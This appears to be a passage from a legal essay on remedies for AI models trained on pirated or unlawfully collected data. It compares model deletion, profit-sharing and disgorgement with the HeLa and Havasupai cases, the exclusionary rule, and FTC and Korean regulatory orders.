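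Someone who pays fair value for a thing in good faith, without notice of another person's claim, can usually keep it. A token price does not count as fair value, so a business that builds a product on free model weights, knowing that the training data were pirated, would probably not have this defense. The *Restatement* treats innocent recipients more leniently and generally makes only conscious wrongdoers give up their profits.

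The estate also wants an order barring Ultragenyx from using the cells without the estate's permission, and a *constructive trust*, which would require the company to hold the cells and the proceeds for the estate's benefit. These demands come closest to a recall, but they would bind only one company.

### The Havasupai settlement

In 1989 members of the Havasupai asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, for help with the tribe's high rate of diabetes. Martin brought in the geneticist Therese Markow, and their team collected blood between 1990 and 1994. Accounts put the number of donors between about 230 and 400. The donors believed the research was only about diabetes, but the consent form, as quoted in *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* (AI/AN means American Indian and Alaska Native), allowed study of "the causes of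 behavioral/medical disorders".

The researchers did not find the genetic link to diabetes they were looking for. They then used the blood for studies of schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration. *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* adds that other researchers got access to samples and data. The migration studies particularly offended the tribe, because its tradition holds that the Grand Canyon is the birthplace of humanity. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out about the other studies in 2003 while listening to a student present a dissertation.

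The tribe and dozens of its members sued. A trial court dismissed the suits, but an appeals court revived them in 2008. That ruling was about what a plaintiff must put in a letter before suing the state, and no court decided who owned the blood.

In April 2010 the university's governing board settled. According to The State Press' *ABOR settles lawsuit with Havasupai tribe over blood samples* (2010), the board apologized and returned about 200 samples. It paid $700,000 to 41 plaintiffs, about $17,000 each if divided equally, and promised to help find money for a clinic and a high school. Phoenix New Times' *Havasupai Tribe Win Nice Settlement From ASU In Scandalous Blood-Sample Case* reports that the board also agreed to return the data from the studies.

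Money could not have replaced the samples. Tilousi explained that the Havasupai bury the dead with everything that belonged to them, and that while a laboratory holds a person's blood, "the transition to the next world is not completed".

### What made return possible

The Havasupai blood was in vials in one university freezer, as The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* describes. The institution that answered for the misuse also held the samples, so one agreement was enough to release them. HeLa cells, unlike frozen blood, multiply, and they have been grown in thousands of places, mostly by people who had nothing to do with the 1951 operation.

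Other scientists also lost little when Arizona State gave up the Havasupai samples, whereas ending work with HeLa cells would have hurt patients. The claimants wanted different things too. Lacks's relatives wanted privacy, recognition and, later, money, none of which required returning the cells. The Havasupai wanted the blood back so they could bury it.

Even the Havasupai got back only the blood that was left. The board could not return blood that the studies had used up or erase what readers had learned from the published results.

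### Open models and closed models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the model is much like HeLa cells. Anyone could have a copy, the developer has no list of who does, and any copy can be used to make more. Taking down the official download stops only newcomers who can't find another source. People had likewise copied the image dataset LAION-5B before its makers withdrew it. Users can also train a copy further, so derivative models multiply much as HeLa strains do.

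An agreement like NIH's could still govern what the developer has not yet released, such as the next version or the training data, but it would need some equivalent of NIH's grants to make people comply. Scientists still use HeLa cells after 75 years, while most users abandon an AI model within a few years for a better one. Retraining the next version on lawful data therefore does more good than it would if people kept using the old one.

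A closed model, whose weights never leave the developer's computers, is more like the Havasupai samples in the freezer. One company holds it, and a judge can order that company to switch it off. But each Havasupai vial held one person's blood, while an ordinary model has no block of weights that belongs to one novelist. Giving the novelist all the weights would also hand over everyone else's contribution, including any private letters the model had memorized.

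The removable experts in Shi and colleagues' FlexOlmo are more like labeled vials, but each is trained on a whole collection, so they don't help an individual writer in a large collection.

Returning the data files usually achieves little. A novelist whose manuscript was copied still has the manuscript, but has lost the chance to refuse. Deleting the file and retraining the model comes closer to restoring that chance than returning a copy would. Returning the data matters more when the developer holds the only copy.

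### A share in control or income

If a model stays in use, its developer could give the people whose data was wrongfully acquired some control over it or part of what it earns, but someone would have to represent them. NIH called the HeLa case unique because the public knows who Lacks and her descendants are, and the Havasupai had a tribal council to represent them. But Books3 had nearly 200,000 titles, and many of their authors are dead or hard to find.

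For contributors to have control, the developer must also still be able to withhold something, such as access for a particular customer, permission for a new use, or release of the weights. The Lacks family has two of the six seats, which give it information and a voice, but the other four members can outvote it. Contributors would need a veto or a majority to stop a use.

Paying victims a share of income requires setting a percentage and having access to the developer's accounts. Every HeLa cell goes back to one woman, so the dispute with Ultragenyx would be about how much of the value comes from her cells and how much from the company's engineering. For a model, a court would have to separate the developer's contribution from those of hundreds of thousands of people. Suppose a model makes a profit of $100 million and a judge, following the cave example, attributes 5 percent of it to pirated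 books. The authors would receive $5 million, or $25 for each of 200,000 titles. Without a comparison model, the 5 percent would be a guess, and the judge would also have to decide whether a share is owed on derivative models and for how long. Shares in the company, which victims accepted in the Clearview AI case, avoid some of these calculations but leave the victims dependent on the company's success.

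The main objection to all of this is that it turns a past wrong into a forced sale. In 1972 the lawyers Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished between a *property rule*, under which nobody may take a thing until its owner agrees to a price, and a *liability rule*, under which the taker may keep it and pay what a court decides. A developer that pirates first and shares its income later has unilaterally replaced the property rule with a liability rule.

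A settlement is somewhat better than a price set by a judge because the victims can refuse it, though they are still bargaining over something that has already happened. For an openly released model, a share of the benefits may be the best remedy left, since refusing it doesn't bring back the copies. The developer of a closed model doesn't have that excuse, because it could withdraw the model.

A share in a model does little for people who would not have sold at any price, such as a novelist who objects to machine-written fiction. Tilousi wanted the blood back rather than a royalty on schizophrenia research. A developer could let each contributor choose between a share and exclusion from all later models, but it would still be using the work of those who chose exclusion until it retired the existing model.

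## Illegally seized evidence and the exclusionary rule

American federal judges have kept illegally seized evidence out of criminal trials since 1914 under the *exclusionary rule*. If the police violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, prosecutors may not use what the police found to prove the victim of the search guilty. Judges then had to decide whether prosecutors could use anything the police found or learned with the help of that evidence. A model trained on wrongfully acquired data raises a similar problem.

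### From seized papers to what the police learned from them

In *Silverthorne Lumber Co., Inc. v. United States* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule to copies. Federal officers arrested Frederick Silverthorne and his father at their homes, and while the two men were in custody, officials took all the books and papers from the family's lumber company without any authority. A judge ordered the originals returned, but the government had already photographed and copied the important ones. Prosecutors used what they had learned to draft a new indictment and to subpoena the originals. When Silverthorne refused to hand them over, the judge fined the company $250 and ordered him jailed until he complied.

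The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that evidence acquired in a forbidden way "shall not be used at all", since otherwise the government could break the law, apologize, and keep everything it had learned. The government could still prove the facts in the papers if it learned them from an independent source. Giving back the papers and keeping the copies is much like deleting pirated books and keeping the model trained on them, although a model, unlike a photograph, usually doesn't preserve whole pages.

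In *Nardone v. United States* (1939), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to illegal wiretaps. Prosecutors were already barred from presenting the recorded conversations, and the Court barred them from using the conversations as leads too. Justice Felix Frankfurter called evidence found in this way "a fruit of the poisonous tree", but said its connection to the wiretap could become so weak that the taint disappeared. The accused must show that the wiretap was illegal and that a substantial part of the case came from it. The government can then show that its evidence had an independent origin. An author suing a developer would struggle to show how much of a model came from pirated books, because the developer has the training records.

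The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963) set the test that courts still use. On a vague tip and without a warrant, narcotics agents broke into James Wah Toy's home behind his San Francisco laundry and handcuffed him in the bedroom where his wife and child were sleeping. Toy denied selling heroin but said a man named Johnny had some. Johnny Yee then gave the agents almost an ounce of heroin and said that Toy and Wong Sun had brought it to him.

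The Court held that prosecutors could use neither Toy's words nor the heroin against him. But it refused to exclude evidence merely because the police would not have found it without breaking the law. The test was whether they had obtained the evidence "by exploitation of that illegality" or by sufficiently different means. Prosecutors could use Wong Sun's statement because, although his arrest was also unlawful, he had gone home and come back voluntarily several days later to make it.

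### The same position, and two exceptions that go further

Judges compare the prosecution's case with the one it would have had if the police had obeyed the law. The U.S. Supreme Court explained this most clearly in *Nix v. Williams* (1984), saying that illegal conduct must not leave the prosecution better off, but that exclusion should leave the police in "the same, not a *worse*, position". Exact unlearning similarly compares a model with the one that training without the wrongfully acquired data would have produced.

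The *independent source* exception is the easiest to justify on this basis. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents forced their way into a Boston warehouse, saw bales of marijuana, and left without touching them. They then got a search warrant without telling the judge about the break-in. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors could use the marijuana if the agents would have sought the warrant anyway.

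*Nix* added an exception for *inevitable discovery*. On Christmas Eve 1968 Robert Williams abducted and killed ten-year-old Pamela Powers in Iowa. The police promised his lawyers not to question him on the drive back to Des Moines, but a detective told him that snow was coming and that the girl's parents deserved a Christian burial for her. Williams then led them to the body. Two hundred volunteers had been searching the area, and one team was two and a half miles from the body when the search stopped. An official testified that they would have needed three to five more hours to find it. The Court let prosecutors use the body as evidence because they had shown that the volunteers would more likely than not have found it. It relied on what the searchers were doing at the time and on the freezing weather, which would have preserved the body. It didn't ask whether the detective had acted in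 bad faith. Justice William Brennan accepted the exception in his dissent but wanted to require stronger proof.

Holmes had written in 1920 that the right against unlawful searches holds even if the government "might" have reached the same result lawfully. The two rulings are compatible if courts distinguish what the police could have done from what they were already doing.

The other two exceptions leave the police better off than if they had obeyed the law. Judges defend them on the ground that exclusion would cost too much and deter too little. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Utah v. Strieff* (2016) concerned *attenuation*, a causal link too weak to justify exclusion. A detective watching a suspected drug house stopped Edward Strieff as he left it, without enough reason to do so. A dispatcher reported an old warrant for a traffic violation, so the detective arrested Strieff, searched him and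 found methamphetamine. The majority weighed three factors:

- *Time.* Only a short time separated the stop from the search, which favored exclusion.
- *Intervening circumstances.* The warrant was valid, older than the investigation and unconnected to the stop.
- *Purpose and flagrancy.* The detective had been negligent at most.

The last two factors outweighed the first, so prosecutors could use the drugs. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that finding a warrant was unsurprising. Utah listed more than 180,000 warrants for minor offenses, and police in Newark had run warrant checks on 39,308 of the 52,235 pedestrians they stopped over four years.

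The *good-faith* exception comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Leon* (1984). Police in Burbank, California, searched several homes under a judge's warrant, and other judges later decided that the evidence had been too weak to justify the warrant. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the drugs the officers found, because punishing an officer for a judge's mistake could not deter police misconduct. The test is whether a reasonably well-trained officer would have known that the search was illegal. The exception does not apply if an officer misleads the judge or relies on a warrant with obvious defects.

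The good-faith exception can matter more than the constitutional right itself. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police used a warrant to make Google hand over location data for phones near a bank robbery. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, a trial judge found the warrant plainly unconstitutional but admitted the data because the police had acted in good faith. The justices ruled in June that obtaining the data was a search. According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, they did not decide whether the good-faith exception applied.

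### One use by one party

Excluding evidence is a much narrower remedy than destroying it. In *Leon* the Court listed uses of illegally seized evidence that are still allowed. Grand juries can question witnesses about it, the government can use it in some civil cases, and prosecutors can use it to challenge a defendant's testimony.

Only the person whose rights the police violated can demand exclusion. In *Wong Sun*, the same heroin was inadmissible against Toy and admissible against Wong Sun, because taking it from Yee had not invaded Wong Sun's privacy. The rule also binds only the government. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let federal prosecutors use papers that private individuals had stolen, because no official had taken part in the theft.

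A similar order might stop an AI developer from selling a model but let a hospital keep using it, or bar the model from writing novels but let it summarize medical records.

### England and the European Court of Human Rights

English judges traditionally cared whether evidence was relevant, but hardly cared how the police had obtained it. In 1861 a judge said "It matters not how you get it", and added that even stolen evidence would be admissible. Since the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a judge may exclude prosecution evidence that would make the trial unfair, and must exclude a confession unless the prosecution proves that it did not result from oppression. But the Act expressly allows prosecutors to use facts that the police discovered through an excluded confession. An English jury could therefore hear about the body in a case like *Nix* without proof that volunteers would have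 found it.

The rule for evidence obtained by torture is different. In 2005 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that courts may not rely on statements obtained by torture, even if foreign officials carried it out without the British government's involvement. The court reasoned partly that such statements are unreliable and that using them is dishonorable, so it did not need to show that exclusion would deter anyone.

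The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against European governments, considered physical evidence found through a police threat in *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010). Gäfgen had killed an eleven-year-old boy and demanded a ransom. The police thought the boy might still be alive, so an officer, on a superior's orders, threatened Gäfgen with severe pain. Within minutes he told them where the boy was. The German trial court excluded everything he had said under the threat but admitted the body and tire tracks found near it. Gäfgen then confessed again at his trial.

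The European judges found that the threat was inhuman treatment and that Germany had punished the officers too leniently, with small suspended fines. But they held by eleven votes to six that the trial had been fair, because the conviction rested on the new confession and the physical evidence had not affected the outcome. If the treatment had amounted to torture, using the physical evidence would have automatically made the trial unfair. The dissenters doubted that the confession was independent, since Gäfgen made it after the trial court had already admitted the body as evidence.

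The English approach would probably leave a trained model's weights alone and punish the developer separately, because pirated data doesn't make the model less reliable. A model learns medicine as accurately from a pirated textbook as from one the developer paid for. The dissenters' objection in *Gäfgen* also applies to models, because later lawful training starts from weights that the wrongfully acquired data has already shaped.

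### Does exclusion deter the police?

The Supreme Court justifies the rule mainly as a deterrent. Researchers had an unusual chance to test this because states came under the rule at different times. Almost half the states adopted it themselves between 1920 and 1960, according to the political scientist Bradley Canon. The Supreme Court then imposed it on every state in *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961).

Dallin Oaks (1970) compared gambling, drug and weapons cases in Cincinnati before and after *Mapp* and found no clear change in police behavior. Canon's figures from other cities varied much more, and he argued against concluding hastily that the rule had failed. A 1968 study by Columbia law students found that after *Mapp*, New York officers making drug arrests less often reported finding drugs on suspects and more often reported that suspects had dropped them on the ground, where police could pick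 them up without a search. Some officers may have searched fewer people, but others had probably just changed what they wrote in their reports.

Myron Orfield (1987) interviewed 26 narcotics officers in Chicago, who said that losing evidence in court had taught them the law and made them seek warrants more often. This is the most direct evidence that the rule works, but it comes from a small group of specialists describing their own conduct.

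Rubin, in *Effects of Criminal Procedure on Crime Rates*, summarizes his study with Raymond Atkins of the states that *Mapp* forced to change their rules. They estimated that the decision raised larceny by 3.9 percent, burglary by 6.3 percent and assault by 18 percent, with the largest effects in smaller cities. If the estimates are right, the police probably did change their behavior, and crime rose substantially as a result. But crime was rising across the country in the 1960s, and states that had rejected the rule differed in other ways from those that had adopted it. An increase in crime also doesn't show whether the police gave up only illegal searches or some lawful ones too.

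The rule directly caused the loss of only a small percentage of cases. *Leon* cites an estimate by Thomas Davies (1983) that between 0.6 and 2.35 percent of people arrested for felonies escaped prosecution or conviction because of the rule. The higher figure, based on California data, combines 1.4 percent released by police and prosecutors, 0.9 percent released at a hearing or after trial, and 0.05 percent who won on appeal. For drug felonies, the range was 2.8 to 7.1 percent. The majority argued that these small percentages still meant many released felons. It also repeated a 1976 finding that no researcher had established whether the rule deters illegal searches.

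Judging by the studies, exclusion seems to affect officers who regularly see their cases through to court, but nobody has reliably measured how many illegal searches it prevents.

An AI company might respond more strongly than a police officer, because a developer that loses a model loses its product, while an officer who loses a case keeps his salary. But a company can also plan around the exceptions. In *Nix* the Court thought the inevitable discovery exception would not encourage misconduct, partly because an officer can rarely calculate whether the evidence would turn up anyway. A developer with a purchasing department can predict quite well which books it would have bought. If it expects a court to excuse the piracy of those books, it can pirate them now and put off paying.

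### The four exceptions applied to one model

Suppose a developer trains a medical model on 10,000 textbooks. Its engineers downloaded 9,000 of them from a site they knew to be a pirate library, and the company bought the other 1,000 from a data broker whose licenses turned out to be forged. Publishers sue, and the developer relies on all four exceptions to the exclusionary rule.

The developer can show that 2,000 of the downloaded titles were already in an archive it had licensed for training. The archive is an independent source, and a court could let the developer keep the benefit of those titles, since the same text has the same effect on the weights whichever copy it comes from. The court should still check whether the license covers training, since a license to read a book may not, and whether the developer trained on both copies, which would make the model more likely to memorize the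 text.

For another 3,000 titles, the developer can show a contract, signed before the download, for delivery in September. The contract is like the volunteer search already under way in Iowa. The developer would have had the books anyway, but it got them eight months early, so restoring its lawful position would also require a temporary ban or a payment for the head start. The developer claims it could have afforded the remaining 4,000 downloaded books, but that shows only what it might have done. Anthropic bought printed books after pirating digital copies, and those purchases are similarly weak evidence of what it would have done without the piracy.

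The developer argues that the effect of those 4,000 books has faded. It later trained the model on 50 times as much lawful text, and the advantage the books gave it on a medical exam fell from six points to one. A court applying *Strieff* would count the later training in the developer's favor, but would count the engineers' deliberate use of a pirate site heavily against it. The later training also differs from the traffic warrant in *Strieff*, which existed before the stop and was unrelated to it. A smaller advantage on an exam does not show that the model has lost any passages it memorized. If the later text taught the same medicine, the developer would have a better argument under the independent-source exception.

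For the broker's 1,000 books, good faith should protect the developer only if a careful buyer would have believed the licenses were valid. The officers in *Leon* relied on a judge with no stake in the case, but a broker makes money from the sale, so the developer should have to do more than read the broker's assurances. It could ask some of the publishers whether they had granted the licenses, and investigate if the price was suspiciously low. The Court also warned that an officer who obtains a warrant on too little evidence can't rely on good faith by having unsuspecting colleagues carry out the search. By the same logic, a company should not escape responsibility by hiring a contractor to do the downloading.

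If the developer made those checks and the forgeries were convincing, it could keep the benefit of 6,000 books: 2,000 from the archive, 3,000 under contract and 1,000 from the broker. The court would exclude the other 4,000.

### What a court can ignore and a model cannot

A judge in a criminal trial can exclude a document by keeping it from the jury. If 4,000 of the 10,000 textbooks used to train a model were wrongfully acquired, no one can instruct the trained model to answer without them, because all 10,000 adjusted the same weights. The closest equivalent to exclusion is to filter out the 4,000 books before training.

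People also have trouble ignoring what they know. In experiments by Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), judges often failed to disregard information that they had just ruled inadmissible, though they did better when deciding whether a search had been lawful. After a verdict, appeals courts can therefore order a new trial without the improper evidence instead of asking jurors to forget it. Williams had such a trial, and a second jury convicted him in 1977. For a model, the equivalent is retraining on the 6,000 books. A new trial takes days or weeks, while retraining a large model can cost millions of dollars, so a court will be more tempted to accept a lesser remedy.

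Under the *harmless error* rule, a conviction can stand despite improperly admitted evidence if the mistake had little or no chance of changing the result. A developer could similarly argue that 4,000 wrongly acquired textbooks barely affect a model that was also trained on 6,000 others, and a comparison model trained without the 4,000 might prove the developer right. But even if a book doesn't improve the model's exam scores, the model may still be able to recite pages of it, which harms the author.

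*Leon*'s defense of the exceptions also fits models badly. The Court reasoned that a Fourth Amendment violation is complete once the search is over, so using the evidence later "work[s] no new Fourth Amendment wrong". But each disclosure of a memorized passage by a model can be a new wrong. Buying in good faith doesn't prevent that, so even the innocent buyer in the example should have to filter the broker's books out of the model's answers and leave them out of the next training run.

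An output filter is probably the nearest thing to exclusion for an existing model, but the developer would still keep whatever the 4,000 excluded books add to the model, so it would be better off than if it had obeyed the law. An order to delete the whole model would leave the developer worse off than if it had obeyed the law, because it would also lose the benefit of the 6,000 books.

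## Cambridge Analytica and the FTC's orders to delete models

Since 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered several companies to destroy any model they trained even partly on wrongfully acquired data. The first order followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm profiled American voters using data from tens of millions of Facebook accounts.

### Why the 2019 order covered algorithms

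Researchers at the University of Cambridge had found that the public pages a person "likes" on Facebook are a good guide to their personality. Cambridge Analytica wanted to sell this kind of profiling to political campaigns. Noah Phillips recounts in *Opinion of the Commission* that the firm worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a lecturer at the university. His Facebook app could still collect data about its users' friends after Facebook had stopped new apps from doing so.

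In the summer of 2014 the project paid Americans a few dollars each to answer a survey and let the app copy their profiles. At first half of the participants refused to share their profiles, so the organizers added a promise that the app would not download names or "any other identifiable information". But it did download each person's Facebook ID, which leads directly to their profile. The app collected data on 250,000 to 270,000 users and 50 to 65 million of their friends.

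Kogan trained an algorithm on survey takers' answers and Facebook likes so that it could estimate personality from likes alone. He then applied it to their Facebook friends, who had not taken the survey, and Cambridge Analytica helped match the scores with voter records. Once trained, the algorithm worked without the survey data, and Kogan could score anyone with enough likes, generally at least ten. If the FTC had ordered only the deletion of the Facebook data, the firm could have kept the algorithm it had paid for.

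In July 2019 the FTC announced settlements in which Kogan and Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, agreed to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. The FTC also filed a complaint against the firm, which had gone bankrupt in May 2018 and never answered. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 25, 2019 directed the firm to destroy "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part," from the Facebook data within ten days of the order taking effect, and to confirm under penalty of perjury that it had done so.

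Nobody contested the words "in whole or in part", and the FTC has used similar language in its model deletion orders ever since. Read literally, the words mean that unlearning would not satisfy an order, because even a model that had perfectly unlearned the data would still have originated partly from it.

The order probably achieved little. The Hill's *FTC rules Cambridge Analytica engaged in ‘deceptive practices’ with Facebook data mining* called its practical effect unclear because the company had already closed. There was also reason to doubt assurances that the data had been deleted. After newspapers reported on the project in December 2015, Kogan and the firm's British affiliate certified to Facebook that they had deleted the data, but according to Phillips, other people or companies still had it.

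### Everalbum and the orders that followed

The FTC did not yet apply this remedy consistently. Also in 2019, it fined Google over children's data on YouTube and Facebook over its privacy practices, but let both companies keep the algorithms they had built. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented in both cases. He objected that Google's fine would not remove the value its algorithm had gained from the data. When the FTC used the remedy in its January 2021 settlement with the company Everalbum, he welcomed it as "an important course correction".

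Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. According to the FTC, it broke its promises to use face recognition only on the photos of users who agreed and to delete the photos of users who closed their accounts. It trained face-recognition software on faces from users' photos combined with public datasets, and also offered the software to business customers. The FTC gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any models it had developed wholly or partly with the users' data. The company also had to destroy its "face embeddings", the lists of numbers that represent individual faces, for users who had not consented to them.

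Everalbum's compliance is the best documented because the FTC agreed to publish the company's report, as Biometric Update noted in *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. Everalbum had by then renamed itself Paravision. In May 2022 its chief executive swore that the company had confirmed the deletions on time and that the technology it then sold was not derived from Ever app photos. A spokesperson had already told The Register that in September 2020 the company released a new model that used no Ever users' data.

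If that is true, Paravision had replaced the old software eight months before the final order, so destroying it did the company little harm. The only public evidence of the deletion is the company's own statement, although the FTC could demand records and interview employees.

In April 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the part of the FTC Act the agency usually relied on in court did not let it recover money from wrongdoers. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the Act. The law professor Margot Kaminski, writing in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, suggests that the commissioners may have been developing orders to delete models as a replacement for the tools they were losing. The timing only partly supports this, because the Cambridge Analytica order and the Everalbum settlement came before the ruling.

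Some other laws do allow fines for a first violation, including the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The FTC used that law against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which had marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The Justice Department, which filed the case for the FTC, announced a $1.5 million penalty and the deletion of data and algorithms. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers who advise companies on such cases, note that the settlement also barred the companies from "benefitting from" the data without parents' consent.

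The table lists the main orders after the one against Cambridge Analytica.

| Company | Final order | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy besides data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | 2021 | It misled users about face recognition and deletion | Models developed wholly or partly with their data |
| WW and Kurbo | 2022 | They collected children's data without parents' consent | Models developed wholly or partly with that data |
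| Ring | 2023 | It mishandled customers' home videos | Models developed by reviewing and labeling the videos, unless deletion was technically infeasible |
| Edmodo | 2023 | It unlawfully collected children's data through a school platform | Models developed wholly or partly with that data |
| Rite Aid | 2024 | Its face recognition misidentified customers as criminals | Models derived wholly or partly from customers' images |
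| Avast | 2024 | It sold browsing data after promising to block tracking | Models, algorithms and software based on that data |
| X-Mode, Gravy Analytics, Mobilewalla | 2024–2025 | They unlawfully sold or used location data | Models developed wholly or partly with that data |

Unlike in the other cases, the main complaint against Rite Aid was about how the drugstore chain used its software. Staff had followed, banned or reported customers whom the system wrongly flagged. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) describes the case as the first time the FTC used its power over unfair practices against an allegedly discriminatory use of AI. The chain also had to tell any outside companies that had received the images to delete the models they had trained on them.

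Little is public about whether these companies complied, beyond Paravision's report. Several had stopped using the technology before the FTC acted. Avast closed Jumpshot, the subsidiary that sold the browsing data, in 2020, and Rite Aid stopped using face recognition the same year. Edmodo shut down its platform in 2022. None of these companies lost its main product because of an order, so the cases are weak evidence of how a company would react if it did.

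The FTC chose a milder remedy against Amazon in 2023, after alleging that the company had unlawfully kept recordings of children talking to its Alexa voice assistant and used them to improve speech recognition. Amazon could keep its existing models, but it could not build or improve others with the recordings it had to delete.

### OkCupid and the FTC's retreat

The FTC has been more reluctant to order deletion since the change of administration in 2025. On March 30, 2026, it announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. OkCupid had given user photos, location data and demographic data to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company in which one of OkCupid's founders had a financial interest. Hughes and Whitford report that the companies only had to stop misrepresenting their privacy practices, and did not have to pay anything or delete any data. The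 FTC also required no deletion in its $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data.

Clarifai deleted the material anyway. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted three million photos, which OkCupid had given it in 2014. Nine days later, it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had deleted the models trained on them. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use, so outsiders cannot tell what it gained from them.

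The FTC has also set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing tool (Hogan Lovells, *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*). But it still orders companies to delete data. In June 2026 it told an education company to delete unnecessary records after a breach that exposed the data of more than 10.1 million students (Mealey's, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*, 2026).

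### South Korea's order against Alipay

In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, ordered a model destroyed. Kakao Pay, a Korean mobile payment service, had sent data on about 40 million users to the Chinese payment company Alipay without the users' consent. Alipay, working for Apple, used the data to build the model, which scored how likely each user was to have too little money to cover a purchase. Apple used the scores in billing its customers. Most of the 40 million had never linked Kakao Pay to an Apple account.

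The commission fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won, roughly $4 million, and Apple about 2.4 billion won. It ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model. Deletion suited this case because the model had one narrow purpose and depended on the disputed data. Destroying it would waste little lawful work, whereas destroying a general chatbot would waste much more.

### What disgorgement normally takes

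FTC officials call model deletion "algorithmic disgorgement", but ordinary disgorgement is narrower. It takes only the net profit that the wrongdoer made from the wrong.

In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investments, may recover no more than a wrongdoer's net profits, and that the money should generally go to the victims. Charles Liu and his wife had raised nearly $27 million from foreign investors for a cancer-treatment center in California, and spent most of it on marketing, salaries and themselves. A trial court had ordered them to give up almost everything they had raised. After the Supreme Court's ruling, the lower courts had to consider deducting legitimate expenses. The justices mentioned lease payments and medical equipment, which arguably had value apart from the fraud. By the same reasoning, an AI developer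 could ask to deduct what it spent on processors and engineers, though a court may refuse deductions when a business is entirely unlawful.

Courts apportioned infringers' profits long before the FTC ordered companies to delete models. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1940), a film studio had copied parts of a play for a Joan Crawford film that made a net profit of about $588,000. The trial judge gave the playwrights all of it. The appeals court reduced their share to a fifth because much of the profit came from the stars, the director and the studio's name. The studio's experts had put the play's share at 5 to 12 percent. The Supreme Court upheld the one-fifth award and accepted that a reasonable approximation was enough.

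Whoever has to prove what share of the profit came from the infringement is at a considerable disadvantage. Under the US Copyright Act, the copyright owner only has to prove the infringer's revenue, and the infringer must then prove its expenses and any profit that came from other sources. This suits AI cases, because the developer has the training records and can afford to train comparison models.

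A court can also count only the profits of the companies being sued. In *Dewberry Group v. Dewberry Engineers* (2025), a trademark case, the Supreme Court unanimously threw out an award of about $43 million because the trial court had included the profits of affiliates that the plaintiff had not sued. Someone suing an AI company that trains its models in one subsidiary and sells them through another would therefore have to choose the defendants carefully.

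The FTC can order a company to delete a model without calculating the company's net profit or how much of it came from the wrongdoing. Wilf-Townsend argues that the FTC can still issue these orders after *AMG* because deletion involves no money and prevents future use. But this argument treats deletion as an ordinary injunction, which judges grant to prevent harm and do not normally use to punish. It is therefore stronger when a model would go on disclosing private data than when the only objection is that the company profited from the model.

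### One unlawful record

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because a single unlawful record is enough to require deleting a whole model. Under that rule, OpenAI could have to delete its main models over one 500-word blog post. He calculates that Shakespeare's complete works contain about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009 percent of the 13 trillion tokens that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. If training on Shakespeare had been unlawful, deleting GPT-4 would also destroy its ability to write software and translate, which depends very little on his works.

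He also worries about how private plaintiffs would use the rule. A writer whose lawful claim is worth a few hundred dollars could threaten to have a company's most valuable asset destroyed and demand a settlement based on the model's value. The company might pay even if the claim was weak.

The argument is convincing for one blog post but less so for a whole pirated library, whose books may matter collectively even if no single book does.

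### One book or all the books

Suppose a developer trained a model on lawful text and 100,000 pirated books. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the books are all equally useful, and that the model's yearly profit in millions of dollars depends on the number of them, n, in the training data:

profit = 60 + 40 · (1 − e^(−n/20,000))

The model would earn $60 million without any of the books and earns $99.7 million with all 100,000. Later books add less than the first ones because they repeat much of what the model has already learned. The table shows how much profit the developer would lose by training without some of them.

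| Pirated books left out | Lost profit | Lost profit per book left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13 | $13 |
| 1,000 | $13,800 | $14 |
| 50,000 | $3.0 million | $60 |
| 90,000 | $24.0 million | $267 |
| 100,000 | $39.7 million | $397 |

If 100,000 authors sued one at a time, and each proved only what the model would lose without that author's book, the developer would owe them about $1.3 million in total. If they sued together, it would owe them $39.7 million. The difference comes entirely from which books the court counts together.

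Meta won *Kadrey v. Meta* in 2025 against 13 authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In its court papers, Meta cited expert evidence that a single book changed its model's scores on standard tests by less than 0.06 percent, which it called no different from noise. That may well be true of one book, but the figure can't be scaled up to a library. Multiplying 0.06 percent by 100,000 books would give an absurd improvement of 6,000 percent. The figure only shows that the effect of one book was too small to measure.

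Business Insider reported in 2025 that, according to other documents in the case, Meta's researchers had compared models trained with and without many books from Library Genesis. The books improved some question-answering scores by several percent. Such experiments are much closer to what a court needs, although a higher test score does not directly measure profit.

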